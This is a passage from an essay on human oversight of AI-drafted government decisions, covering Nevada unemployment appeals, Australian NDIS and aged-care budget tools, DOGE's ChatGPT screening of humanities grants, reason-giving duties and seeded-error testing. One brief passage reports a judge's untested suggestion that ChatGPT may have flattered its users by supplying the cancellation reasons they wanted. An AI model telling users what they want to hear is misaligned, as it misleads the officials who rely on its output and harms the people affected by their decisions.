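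The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs, but an average accuracy figure may not be enough. Cohen and colleagues told the 27 puzzle students that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time, yet the students' accuracy stayed below 50 percent after they saw its answers. A referee also can't use an average to identify which of today's drafts is wrong.

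Directing attention to doubtful cases is more promising. Using data from the 100-student puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5 percent if the AI's answer had stood whenever its probabilities strongly favoured one option and the student's answer had stood otherwise. Students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves were right 60.5 percent of the time. But the researchers calculated this after the experiment, and on the LSAT questions the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. A referee who checked only the drafts the system was unsure about would miss those errors. An agency could also plant known errors among real drafts, which would keep errors from becoming too rare and help measure whether its staff notice them.

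### Blame for disagreeing

Officials may also sign a draft they doubt because disagreeing is more trouble than signing. Under the workflow planned in Nevada, DETR would investigate the discrepancy whenever a referee revised a draft. That is a sensible way to find faults in the system, but it also means that only revised drafts would draw scrutiny.

No experiment described here isolates the fear of being blamed for overriding AI, and the nearest evidence concerns the opposite worry. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI recommendations when their reliance was public, by an amount equivalent to overruling 14 percent of the recommendations that other workers had accepted. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* suggests this may be because someone who always follows the AI can seem to be making little effort. In an office where managers praise fast turnaround,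 officials might instead worry that overriding the AI would make them seem slow or difficult.

The hotline staff in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* overrode wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval, so extra procedure doesn't always stop people from disagreeing. The paper also cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. But if a referee must explain herself only when she rejects a draft, signing it is still easier. An agency could ask her for the same short explanation, naming the evidence she checked, for a random sample of the drafts she accepts. This rule still needs to be tested with real officials.

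## Giving officials the power and time to revise a reason

A referee may issue a draft she knows is wrong, like the colleague in the invented unemployment appeal whose software gave him no way to change it. To change a draft, a referee needs legal authority to decide differently, access to the file, enough time to check and rewrite the reasons, and an employer that won't penalise her for disagreeing.

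Software can take away authority that a statute gives. An agency can check for this before launch by asking a referee to reverse a draft on the real system and timing how long it takes.

### Three revisions to the unemployment draft

The draft denies benefits because the worker "never raised" the cut in her hours. Suppose the referee then obtains the worker's email to her manager. The kind of revision the referee has to make depends on what the email says.

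| What the email says | Revision | What the referee now writes | What she must recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asks about holiday dates | Correct a fact | The worker emailed her manager before resigning, but did not raise the cut | Whether she raised it in some other way |
| It asks for her old hours back, but adds that she is leaving for college anyway | Replace the ground | The worker raised the cut, but did not resign because of it | Her reason for leaving, which the draft had accepted |
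| It asks for her old hours back, and she sent it before resigning | Change the outcome | The worker had good cause to resign and can receive benefits | Every condition in the rule |

In all three cases, the referee also deletes the precedent about shift times and the remark about hardship, which support none of these results.

Correcting a fact looks like a small change, so an official may stop after editing the sentence. But the new sentence still includes the claim that the worker never raised the cut, and an email about holidays doesn't rule out that the worker raised it in conversation. The referee has to check the testimony for any other contact before she signs.

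When the referee replaces the draft's ground with a new one, she may be relying on something the hearing didn't cover. The draft accepted that the worker resigned because of the cut, so perhaps nobody asked the worker about the new ground. The referee should let the worker respond to it first. She should also ask herself whether she would have noticed the remark about college if the draft had awarded benefits. If not, she may be trying to save the draft's result.

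Changing the outcome takes the most work in this case. To award benefits, the referee must find that the cut was large, that the worker resigned because of it, and that she raised it before resigning. The draft made no finding on the size of the cut, so the referee has to write one. Reversing a mistaken award would usually be quicker, because the referee would only need to find that the worker failed one condition. If an agency allows the same time for every review, wrong denials are therefore harder to correct than wrong awards.

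### A disability budget that staff may not change

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for about 750,000 people. An official called a delegate approves each participant's plan. At present, software helps draft and cost the plan, and staff can amend it. In 2024, Parliament authorised a different process called new framework planning.

*NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons, 2025) describes how managers explained the process to several hundred staff in Queensland in November 2025. An assessor from the agency that runs the scheme holds a structured conversation with the participant and adds a questionnaire about their circumstances. The assessor checks the information with the participant, then enters it into a tool based on I-CAN, an established instrument for measuring support needs. The system then generates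 a budget. A director told staff that this budget was "not a recommendation". The delegate could accept the assessment behind it or request a new one, but could not change the budget.

The delegate's problem can arise without generative AI. I-CAN has been in use for about 20 years, and an ordinary formula could turn its scores into a budget. The problem would be the same if a language model had written a page of reasons to go with the figure.

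A new assessment can correct factual errors but not problems with the budget formula. For example, a man may need someone with him overnight because of seizures. If the assessor recorded that he sleeps safely alone, a new assessment can correct this. But if the assessor recorded the seizures accurately and the formula allows too little for night care, a second assessment will produce the same budget. On the reported account, the delegate could have a fact corrected but could not replace the ground for the decision or change the outcome directly.

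Disagreeing would also take more effort than agreeing. SBS reported that the interviews would last one to three hours, so even a partial repeat could take a lot of staff time. The participant takes a risk too. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) explains that a replacement assessment may reduce the participant's assessed needs.

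Accounts of the appeal process differ. A manager told staff that, according to legal advice, the Administrative Review Tribunal could order the agency to do another assessment but could no longer change a plan itself. The department later wrote in a fact sheet that the tribunal "stands in the shoes of the original decision maker". The tribunal can examine whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the delegate applied the budget rules correctly, and it can arrange a replacement assessment.

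These accounts differ less than they seem to. A tribunal with only the delegate's powers cannot choose a budget that the delegate could not have chosen. It could presumably correct a delegate who misapplied the formula, which is more than the staff briefing suggested, but it could not decide that the formula gave too little for night care.

### The arguments for and against the fixed budget

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Rules* (2026) says an independent review found the current planning system inconsistent and inequitable. The department says planners have no standard way to record a person's support needs, and blames this for inconsistent decisions and a growing number of disputes. The agency told Lyons that the new model would reduce human error and save participants the time and money they spend on medical evidence. The argument about medical evidence is serious,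 because people who can afford expensive reports have an advantage if those reports influence budgets. NDIS's *a new way of planning* also promises that trained staff will "always" approve plans and will spend more time with participants.

Critics doubt that a delegate's approval means much if the delegate cannot change the budget. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, reject the agency's claim that the system is not automated, arguing that human involvement makes a process less automated "only if the human has real power over the outcome". The Disability Representative Organisations, a group of advocacy bodies, objected that participants had no clear guarantee that anyone would consider their written evidence. Amaze (2026), an autism organisation, warned that nobody had yet tested the assessment tool's validity with autistic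 people and that the government had published very little about how it would calculate budgets.

Both sides can use the same appeal figures. Lyons reports that people brought 7,132 new tribunal cases against the agency in the year to June 2025, and that the agency's decision changed in 73 percent of them. Brennan and colleagues conclude that tribunal review is an essential safeguard. The agency could reply that staff had discretion when they made those decisions and often used it badly. The 73 percent figure covers only people who appealed, so it isn't the error rate for all plans, but it is still a reason to improve first decisions and to keep a tribunal that can correct them. The agency can use a standard assessment and still let a delegate depart from the budget for recorded reasons.

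The legal objection is narrower than the practical one because it applies only where a statute gives officials a discretion. Brennan and colleagues cite a warning from the New South Wales Ombudsman that a system's outputs are unlawful if it stops officials from exercising that discretion. However, NDIS law now requires the budget to follow a method set out in rules. If the rules leave the delegate no discretion over the amount, the system cannot take any away, and the objection is to Parliament's choice rather than to how the agency carries it out.

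### What Parliament enacted in 2026

A separate 2026 bill covered automation more generally. As introduced, according to Brennan and colleagues, it let the agency's chief executive arrange for computers to take actions that involve discretion or judgment. The chief executive alone could replace a computer's decision with a better one and could not delegate that power to staff. Brennan and colleagues predicted a bottleneck, since every request for correction would go to one office. They also feared that participants might lose internal review of these decisions, because the chief executive cannot review their own decisions.

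The lower house amended the bill on 1 July. The amendments require the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they begin, and they require an independent review of the reforms in 2029 (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026).

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) summarises the Senate's amendments of 18 August and lists none on automation. One amendment lets the chief executive use judgment to reduce a new-style budget if the participant later receives compensation. Lawmakers evidently accepted that a calculated budget sometimes needs human judgment, but this power can only lower the budget. A separate amendment lets the agency increase funding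 for people who need continuous care and would otherwise lose it through a ministerial cut.

Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, and the Governor-General signed it the next day. The newsletter abilityNEWS reported that the Greens and crossbenchers still thought the automation powers were too broad. According to the NDIS (2026), the changes in effect by late August included new limits on requests for early plan reassessments and a ministerial power to set maximum prices.

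New framework planning does not start until 1 April 2027, so no delegate has yet had to accept one of its budgets. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, asks when the agency should arrange a replacement assessment. It says details of the budget calculation will follow later in the year, after more testing. The consultation closes on 14 October, according to the Australian Autism Alliance's *New Framework Planning and NDIS Supports Consultation*. The restriction on staff is therefore still a reported plan, and the final rules could give delegates more discretion.

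### The aged-care tool that assessors could not override

Australia's aged-care system has already used a similar restriction. Assessors collect information about an older person, and software called the Integrated Assessment Tool assigns a level of funding. The government made the tool mandatory in November 2025, and assessors could not override it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened were given a lower level of support. An assessor who had seen that decline in person would have had good reason to question the result but could not change it.

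The health department had received 834 requests for internal review by March 2026. Without the total number of assessments, this figure does not show how often the tool was wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. A coalition of senators also passed a bill through the upper house that would require the tool to "support, not replace" assessors' professional judgment. The lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported on the dispute.

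### How long a proper check takes

Legal authority is of little use to an official who has no time to check the draft. Suppose a draft ruling contains eight facts that take two minutes each to trace and three authorities that take four minutes each to read:

(8 × 2) + (3 × 4) = 28 minutes

That is near the top of the 10 to 30 minutes that Nevada's DETR expects a check to take. It doesn't include the time needed to read the draft, search the file for omitted evidence and make any revisions.

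In seven working hours, a referee could check 15 such drafts at 28 minutes each, or handle 35 at 12 minutes each. If her target is 15 and one draft needs an extra hour of rewriting, she can meet the target only by working late or by signing about two other drafts unchecked. An agency should set its targets from the average time per draft, including drafts that need revision. If one draft in ten needs an extra hour, the average rises from 28 to 34 minutes, and the target should fall to 12.

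Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, discuss a plan that the Washington Post obtained from the US DOGE Service, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. DOGE wanted to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026 and save 93 percent of the working hours. A person would spend 12 minutes reviewing each AI-generated proposal. In that time, an official could check only six of the facts in the example above, or only its three authorities. A regulatory proposal is likely to contain many more of both. Checking 40 facts and 15 authorities by the same method would take two hours and 20 minutes.

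The plan also allowed 0.01 seconds for each public comment. At that rate, an official would spend under 17 minutes on 100,000 comments, so nobody would read them. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency working this way would risk breaching its legal duties to deliberate and to consider comments. They note that a federal appeals court has warned officials against relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries of comments. They call their analysis provisional and say that the expected wave of deregulation had not appeared when they wrote.

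The US Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with Gemini, Google's language model, according to a ProPublica report discussed in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026). The department's general counsel said that getting a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and officials expected AI to do 80 to 90 percent of the work. The 20 minutes is for producing a draft, whereas DOGE's 12 minutes is for reviewing one.

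A rule drafted quickly can still be checked carefully. If a regulation normally takes 1,000 hours of work, a 90 percent saving still leaves 100 hours, which could be enough for a thorough check. Even DOGE's 93 percent saving would leave 70. How the transport department reportedly planned to use the remaining time is more worrying. Staff feared that their job would be to proofread, and the general counsel said that he wanted rules that were "good enough". Proofreading would not reveal that a cited safety study had found the opposite of what the draft claimed. Ascher argues that the law may require officials to confirm the reasoning independently, but acknowledges that courts have not tested this argument.

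### When only disagreement brings an investigation

Under Nevada's planned workflow, DETR would investigate whenever a referee revised a draft. Invented figures can show how this rewards agreement. Suppose explaining a revision to investigators takes the referee 30 minutes, and signing a wrong draft carries a one in ten chance that the case comes back to her and takes three hours. Signing then takes 18 minutes of her time on average, so it saves her time even when she is certain the draft is wrong. The time needed to rewrite the ruling would make the difference larger.

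Most referees care about more than their own time, and many would revise the draft anyway. But the agency would be relying on their conscience to overcome a disincentive it had created. The same applies to an NDIS delegate who can either approve a budget or send a tired participant to another interview.

The rule also hides errors from the agency. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and referees revise 60 of them and sign everything else. Investigating those 60 would help engineers find faults in the tool, but nobody would look at the 40 wrong drafts that went out. DETR would see referees agreeing with 94 percent of drafts and might take this as proof that the tool is accurate, although a very low override rate can also be a warning sign.

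DETR could instead review a random tenth of all decisions, whether or not the referee had changed the draft. In this example, that would mean about 94 signed drafts and six revised ones, and a referee could not avoid review by agreeing with the draft. Investigators should expect to find about four of the 40 missed errors. The engineers would still need to know about every revision, but a one-line note identifying the faulty finding would be enough. DETR should not use these notes to judge a referee's performance, or they will discourage disagreement in the same way.

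### Whether free overrides bring back inconsistency

Officials who can override a system freely may reintroduce the problems it was meant to solve. For example, two delegates could receive identical assessments of two people with the same needs, and one could add money because she found the participant sympathetic. Officials might also override harsh results less often for people from stereotyped minorities, as the experiments on teachers' performance suggest, which would bias the final decisions even if the tool treated every group alike. Research has also found that most judges do worse than an algorithm when they override it.

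These are good reasons to restrict overrides, but not to abolish them. The agency can require the official to identify what is wrong with the output and cite the evidence. If a delegate writes "the assessment omits his night-time seizures, which his neurologist documents", a colleague can check it, which would be impossible if the delegate wrote only "this budget feels too low".

Some kinds of revision also carry more risk of bias than others. An official has little room for favouritism when she corrects a figure to match a payslip, so she should be able to do it without permission. She has much more room when she changes an outcome because she weighs the evidence differently, so the agency could ask a second official to decide the same file without seeing the first decision, and compare the results. It should do this for some accepted drafts too, so that officials don't avoid changing outcomes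 to escape the comparison.

Brennan and colleagues themselves recommend that staff be able to replace an automated decision only if the new decision is at least as accurate, and that staff not replace a favourable decision with a harmful one without clear grounds. These limits would protect participants from arbitrary cuts, but they would not stop one delegate from being more generous than another, at extra cost to the scheme.

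Consistency also has limited value if the system is consistently wrong. A formula that allows too little for night care will underfund everyone who has seizures at night. If ten delegates increase budgets to cover night care and record why, the agency can correct the formula, and the next participant with the same needs won't depend on finding a delegate willing to override it.

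## Defending the reason to the person affected and to a court

The hardest objections to a reason are those the draft does not address, because the official can't answer them by repeating the draft. She has to answer them from the evidence and the law, in the written decision or at a reopened hearing, or an agency lawyer may have to do so on her behalf months later.

### An objection the draft did not foresee

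Suppose the email in the invented unemployment appeal turns out to be about holiday dates, so the referee corrects the finding but still denies benefits. The worker objects that she did tell the manager she was unhappy about the cut, because she asked in the email how many days off she would get "now that I'm only on 22 hours".

An inadequate reply would be: "The evidence as a whole does not establish that you raised the matter with your employer in a sufficient manner." The referee could send this sentence to anyone who lost on the same ground. It doesn't mention the email, so the worker can't tell whether the referee read it.

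An adequate reply would be: "I read your email. You mentioned your new hours but asked only about holidays. The rule requires you to raise the cut itself, and you didn't tell your manager in the email that you objected to it. At the hearing I asked whether you had spoken to him about it, and you said no." The worker may still disagree, and another careful referee might side with her, but she now knows which reading of the email to challenge if she appeals.

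A referee without an answer might ask the AI system to explain why the email doesn't count. It would probably write a convincing paragraph, and an equally convincing one for the worker if the referee asked for that instead. She would be no closer to knowing which was right, and the paragraph would be a new justification that had played no part in her decision. She can still ask the system to find every passage about hours or holidays, because she can read those passages herself. If she still has no answer, she should reconsider the finding.

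### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The fullest public account of officials trying to defend AI-written reasons is in Judge Colleen McMahon's ruling in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, archives and museums. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million, and the ruling struck down the cancellations.

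By law, NEH's chairperson awards grants after hearing from a council of private citizens. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), so NEH staff rated existing grants by how closely they related to DEI and similar subjects. Two men from DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or awarded grants before.

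Fox used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants that the staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted in each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain the answer in under 120 characters (about 20 words). Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither man read the grant applications.

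With a question that broad, almost any mention of culture or history could produce a yes. ChatGPT flagged a project to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra because sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promoted diversity. It also flagged a whaling museum that had promised an "inclusive" exhibit. It answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans but no for a project with veterans in West Texas, saying the Texas project "focuses on veterans". That reason applied equally to the discussions, though the two projects differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison.

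Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the results to NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He emailed Fox to recommend continuing grants whose rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE then drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them.

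### What the officials said under oath

McDonald later testified that he had been the "final decider", but he could not defend the decisions. He agreed that some of the rationales made no sense, and he did not know why an encyclopedia of Virginia had kept its grant when other projects related to inclusiveness had lost theirs. McMahon concluded that someone who cannot explain why some grants survived and others did not is not exercising meaningful authority. She had stronger evidence, including McDonald's own email, but she also treated his inability to defend the choices as a sign that he had not made them. A court could draw the same inference about a referee who can't explain a ruling she signed.

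Fox could explain some of the choices, but his explanations weakened the government's case. ChatGPT had flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans after the Civil War, because it dealt with an event that affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed with that classification and testified that the film focused on "a specific race, here being Black". His testimony defended the reason ChatGPT had given, which was unlawful.

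The government's lawyers argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, not the government's, and Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. McMahon compared the government's argument to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for invented citations, and held that classifications the government adopts are its "own for constitutional purposes".

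### What the ruling decides about AI

McMahon held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment, because the government had punished grant holders for viewpoints it disliked and for their perceived association with the Biden administration. She also held that the government had discriminated by race, sex, religion and other protected characteristics, and that DOGE had no legal power to cancel NEH grants at all. None of these holdings depends on AI, so the government would still have lost if Fox had written every rationale without it.

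The judge did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the main US statute on how federal agencies make decisions. Those claims concerned whether the government had considered each grant properly. The case therefore doesn't establish that AI-written reasons are arbitrary or that officials may not use ChatGPT. Its point about AI is that an agency has to answer for any system output it adopts. The decision came from a trial court, so it may persuade other courts but doesn't bind them.

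McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT might have sensed that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please the user. That is plausible, but nobody tested it, and ChatGPT answered no for some projects.

In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) observes that the exchange with ChatGPT made the government's motive unusually clear. An official who gives a human assistant the same instruction aloud leaves no transcript. Ascher writes that DOGE used the tool's output as the basis for ending more than 1,400 grants, but this overstates its role, since McMahon counted 1,057 that the government had marked as DEI. Ascher is right in his main advice that agencies should use language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully review the output.

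The judgment required the government to withdraw the termination letters but not to pay out the grants immediately. On the day of the ruling, it was unclear whether the government would appeal, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). The government normally has 60 days to appeal such a judgment. Ascher's article, published on 2 July, shortly before that period would have ended, mentions no appeal, but the government may still have filed one.

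### What reviewing courts ask for

In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court held that the APA requires an agency to examine the relevant data and explain its decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a dispute over a census question, the court added that agencies must offer "genuine justifications". Courts disregard reasons that an agency first offers in litigation, as in the teen pregnancy case. The APA applies to federal agencies, so state law sets the standard for a referee in Nevada.

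Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. The Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the duty to give reasons part of the right to good administration. The Court of Justice asks whether the reasoning is clear enough for the person affected to understand the decision and for a court to review it. These provisions apply mainly to the EU's own institutions, so a caseworker in a member state will usually look to national law.

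Denmark's Public Administration Act requires a written decision to come with reasons unless it gives the person everything they asked for. The reasons must cite the legal rules and, where those rules leave the authority discretion, give the main considerations that determined how the authority used it. Where necessary, they must also briefly describe the facts that mattered most.

Suppose a Danish official signs an AI-written refusal without reading it. If the benefit has a fixed income limit and the draft cites the right rule and income, the text is accurate and contains what the Act requires, so a court would have little to object to in the reasons themselves.

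If the decision involves discretion, however, the text must state which considerations determined how the authority used it. If nobody at the authority weighed any considerations, that statement is false, even if it sounds sensible. The American standard has a similar effect, because an agency must have examined the data even if it lets a system write the explanation. On this reading, good AI-written text can satisfy the duty to give reasons without any deliberation only if the decision involved no discretion.

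A challenger would often find this hard to prove. American courts ordinarily don't question officials about how they reached a decision unless there is a strong sign of bad faith. In the NEH case, the government first produced 27 documents as its complete record, and none of them mentioned AI. McMahon ruled that the record contained no contemporaneous explanation of how anyone had selected the grants, and ordered the government to add to it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT. If the first record had contained a polished, individual reason for each grant, she might not have ordered the government to produce more. Better AI-written text could therefore make a failure to deliberate harder to discover.

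Courts could respond by looking harder when they know that an agency used AI. In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude propose stricter review in three situations: when Congress has left the agency many value judgments, when AI drafts or analyses the substance, and when the subject affects people's rights or safety. They would worry less about AI that retrieves facts or summarises documents for an expert. Both work for Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy organisation, and they offer the list as a starting point for discussion.

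All three factors would have supported strict review of the NEH cancellations. The factors are harder to apply to summaries, because a summary that omits the decisive email can do as much damage as a bad draft. Orbea and Froude also rely partly on the claim that AI cannot currently consider evidence and give reasons. They assert this more than they demonstrate it, and better systems may weaken the claim. Their argument is stronger if it rests on the agency's own duty to examine the data, which remains however well the system reasons.

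### What the decision record should hold

Keeping a proper decision record makes an agency's reasons easier to defend, and easier to challenge when they are bad. The list below is a proposal based largely on what was missing in the NEH case.

| What to keep | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The whole file, and a note of which parts the AI system received | Whether the system missed the email or never had it |
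| The instructions to the system, with definitions of the important terms | What question the system answered |
| The system's name, version and settings | Whether anyone had tested this version, and how to run the case again |
| The first draft, before any edits | Which words the official changed and which she adopted |
| The official's note on the decisive finding | What evidence she checked before she accepted or changed it |
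| Who made the decision, and what they knew about the use of AI | Whether the person with legal authority really decided |
| Messages about the decision, including those on private phones | Whether officials gave each other the same reasons they gave the public |
| The notice to the person affected, and any reply | Whether she had a fair chance to object |

McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The plaintiffs asked McMahon to penalise the government for the messages that had disappeared. She criticised the government's record-keeping but refused, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to hide evidence. A claimant with fewer emails and spreadsheets to rely on might lose without the missing messages.

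Software can store the instructions, versions and edits automatically, so the official has to write only the note on the decisive finding. At three minutes each, notes on 12 rulings would take 36 minutes a day, so the agency has to include that time in its targets.

A record can also mislead, because a log may show that the referee opened page 14 of the transcript but not that she read it. If the AI system also writes her note, the note is no evidence of what she did. She should write it herself and include something specific that a reviewer can compare with the file, such as "email, page 14, asks only about holidays". An agency may also keep a good record and then claim that its drafts and internal messages are privileged. To reduce that risk, it could decide in advance which items it will disclose to anyone who appeals.

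### A dossier on the tool, and deference to audits

A decision record covers one case. Caputo proposes that agencies also keep a record of the tool, which he calls a Model and System Dossier. It would document the model's purpose, which versions the agency has used, and how it evaluated and monitors the model. The dossier would extend the record that courts review, and a material change to the model could require the agency to go through new procedures. Caputo also proposes "deference to audit", under which courts would give more deference to agencies that evaluate their tools in a way others can audit.

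Judges can't test a language model themselves, so the proposal would help them look past a plausible explanation. A judge would learn more from evidence of how the tool performed on a thousand past cases than from another well-written page. By deferring, courts would also reward agencies for looking for their own errors. At NEH, anyone completing such a dossier would have had to record that nobody had evaluated ChatGPT for this task, and McDonald could have seen that before the letters went out.

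The main objection is that an audit measures a tool's average accuracy, but a claimant is contesting one decision. A tool that is right in 95 of 100 appeals may still be wrong about this worker's email.

An audit can also measure the wrong thing, as Nevada's count of correct outcomes did. A general audit of ChatGPT would not have helped at NEH, where the faults were an undefined question and an unlawful criterion. If courts defer to audited tools, agencies may decide that officials no longer need to check the drafts, even though the audit may have tested only the tool and not the officials who use it.

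Someone also has to assess the audit. If the vendor pays for it and chooses the test cases, the judge must again take a technical document on trust. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), American courts reviewing federal agencies under the APA must also decide questions of law for themselves, so they could defer to an audit at most on facts and technical judgments.

A court might still accept an independent audit for a narrower purpose, as evidence that a tool reliably extracts income figures from payslips, provided the audit covered the same version of the tool and the same kind of case. The claimant could rebut that evidence with a payslip showing a different figure. Even with such an audit, the agency should have to answer her specific objection.

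### What the affected person needs

The person affected often knows facts that are missing from the file, so her objection may be the best test a reason receives. Contestability is her ability to challenge a decision effectively. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) published *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems to Make Decisions about Individuals* after a January 2024 workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates. They point out that American due process often requires contestability, and that challenges can also expose errors that affect many people. They want agencies to tell people when an automated system has played a part in a decision, and to design for contestability from the start.

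A person can do little to contest a decision without knowing the specific reason for it. In the NEH case, the AI-written reason had determined the outcome, but the recipient got a different, generic one. One version of the letter said that the grthe recipients' grants no longer served the agency's priorities and "materially" failed to comply with the grant terms, but did not identify any term. It cited the President's agenda and did not mention DEI. The whaling museum could have explained what it meant by an "inclusive" exhibit, but such a letter would not have told it that the word mattered.

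A notice in the invented unemployment case could be short:

"We denied benefits because we found that you did not bring up the cut in your hours before you resigned. We relied on the hearing transcript. An AI system drafted this decision and a referee reviewed it. If you have a message or a witness that shows otherwise, you have 14 days to send us the details. A different referee will read them and can change the decision."

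The first sentence helps the worker most, because she learns from it which fact to dispute. Knowing that AI drafted the decision helps her less, though it may lead her to check whether the draft left something out. A technical description of the model would probably not help her. She also needs to see the file, including any summary the system wrote. Where a tool collects the evidence, as Utah's does, she should be able to correct its summary and timeline before anyone decides the claim.

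Like an AI critic, the second referee needs the original documents, not just the first decision and a summary.

### Why appeals reveal only some errors

Even a good appeals process gives an agency a poor estimate of how often its decisions are wrong. Suppose an agency decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, with 60 mistaken denials and 40 mistaken awards. A quarter of the people it wrongly denied appeal, and four in five of them win. Nobody appeals the mistaken awards. The appeals expose 12 errors. If the agency divided 12 by 1,000, it would report an error rate of 1.2 percent when the true rate was 10 percent.

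Appeals are more likely to miss some errors than others. People who are ill, short of money or unable to read the notice are less likely to appeal, so a tool that fails them in particular could look better than it is. Some people give up because they believe a wrong reason that is stated confidently. Successful appeals can also make a tool look worse than it is, since a claimant may win with new evidence that the first official could not have had.

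Individual appeals are especially poor at revealing a fault that runs through many files, because the person appealing usually sees only her own. The organisers of the Chinese American veterans' project could not have known from their letter that ChatGPT had answered no for veterans in West Texas. The contrast emerged only after the government had to hand over the spreadsheets. The NEH plaintiffs won for everyone because McMahon let them sue as a class. She reasoned that all the grant holders had faced the same process, whether or not the DEI label fitted their project.

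## Testing officials' capacity before the tool is used

Appeals expose only some wrong decisions, and they come too late for the first people affected. To find out sooner whether its officials catch bad drafts, an agency can give them drafts with deliberately planted mistakes, called seeded errors, and count how many they find.

### Green's survey and his remedy

Green sorted the 41 policies in his 2022 survey by what they require of people. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen rely on the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm's output. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

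Green's first finding is that people can't reliably do this work and that training only partly helps. His explanation is that an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it does some task better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than the original task. That explanation fits predictions better than draft rulings, because a referee can check the transcript for a mention of an email, while a caseworker has no way to look up whether a child will come to harm next year.

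Green also finds that oversight rules make flawed tools look safe and shift the blame for their errors onto junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers. A trial would make it harder to shift blame this way, because managers who know that their referees miss three in ten wrong drafts can't plausibly blame every miss on one person's carelessness.

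In the first stage of Green's two-stage remedy, the agency writes a public justification for using the tool. It must show that the use is acceptable at all, that the decision doesn't require too much discretion to involve an algorithm, and that the tool is reliable enough for the stakes. If people will oversee the tool, the agency also needs evidence that they can. Green would start with laboratory experiments on laypeople, which are quick and cheap, and then test practitioners. For draft rulings, experiments on laypeople could show that a screen is confusing but not much else, since laypeople don't know the law.

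In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification, which must be approved before the agency may use the tool. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a public comment procedure.

Experiments can show how many wrong reasons officials would let through, but how many the public should tolerate is a political question. Green stresses that good oversight can't make an illegitimate use legitimate. At the National Endowment for the Humanities, a careful official could have corrected every one of ChatGPT's misclassifications and still have cancelled grants on an unlawful ground.

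### Cost, delay and officials' own mistakes

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give practical reasons not to rely on experiments. Trials need money and people trained in research methods. A result from one office may not hold in another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat a trial after the software or the staff change. The alternative is a checklist of items such as whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. A checklist is cheap but has the same weakness as the paperwork that existing oversight rules require. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and moving to a trial where the answers are unclear. That seems sensible for small festival grants, but unemployment appeals warrant a trial from the start.

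Whether a trial takes less time than the tool would save depends heavily on the number of cases. Suppose an agency expects 10,000 drafts a year, a proper check takes 28 minutes, and writing a ruling without AI takes two hours. In a trial of 200 drafts, the checks would take about 93 hours. A comparison group deciding the same files without AI would need 400 hours, and three experts spending an hour each on every file to settle the right answers would need 600. The trial would take about 1,100 hours in total, while the agency hopes to save more than 15,000 in the first year. An office with 500 cases would save only about 770 hours, so it would have to share a trial with offices that do similar work.

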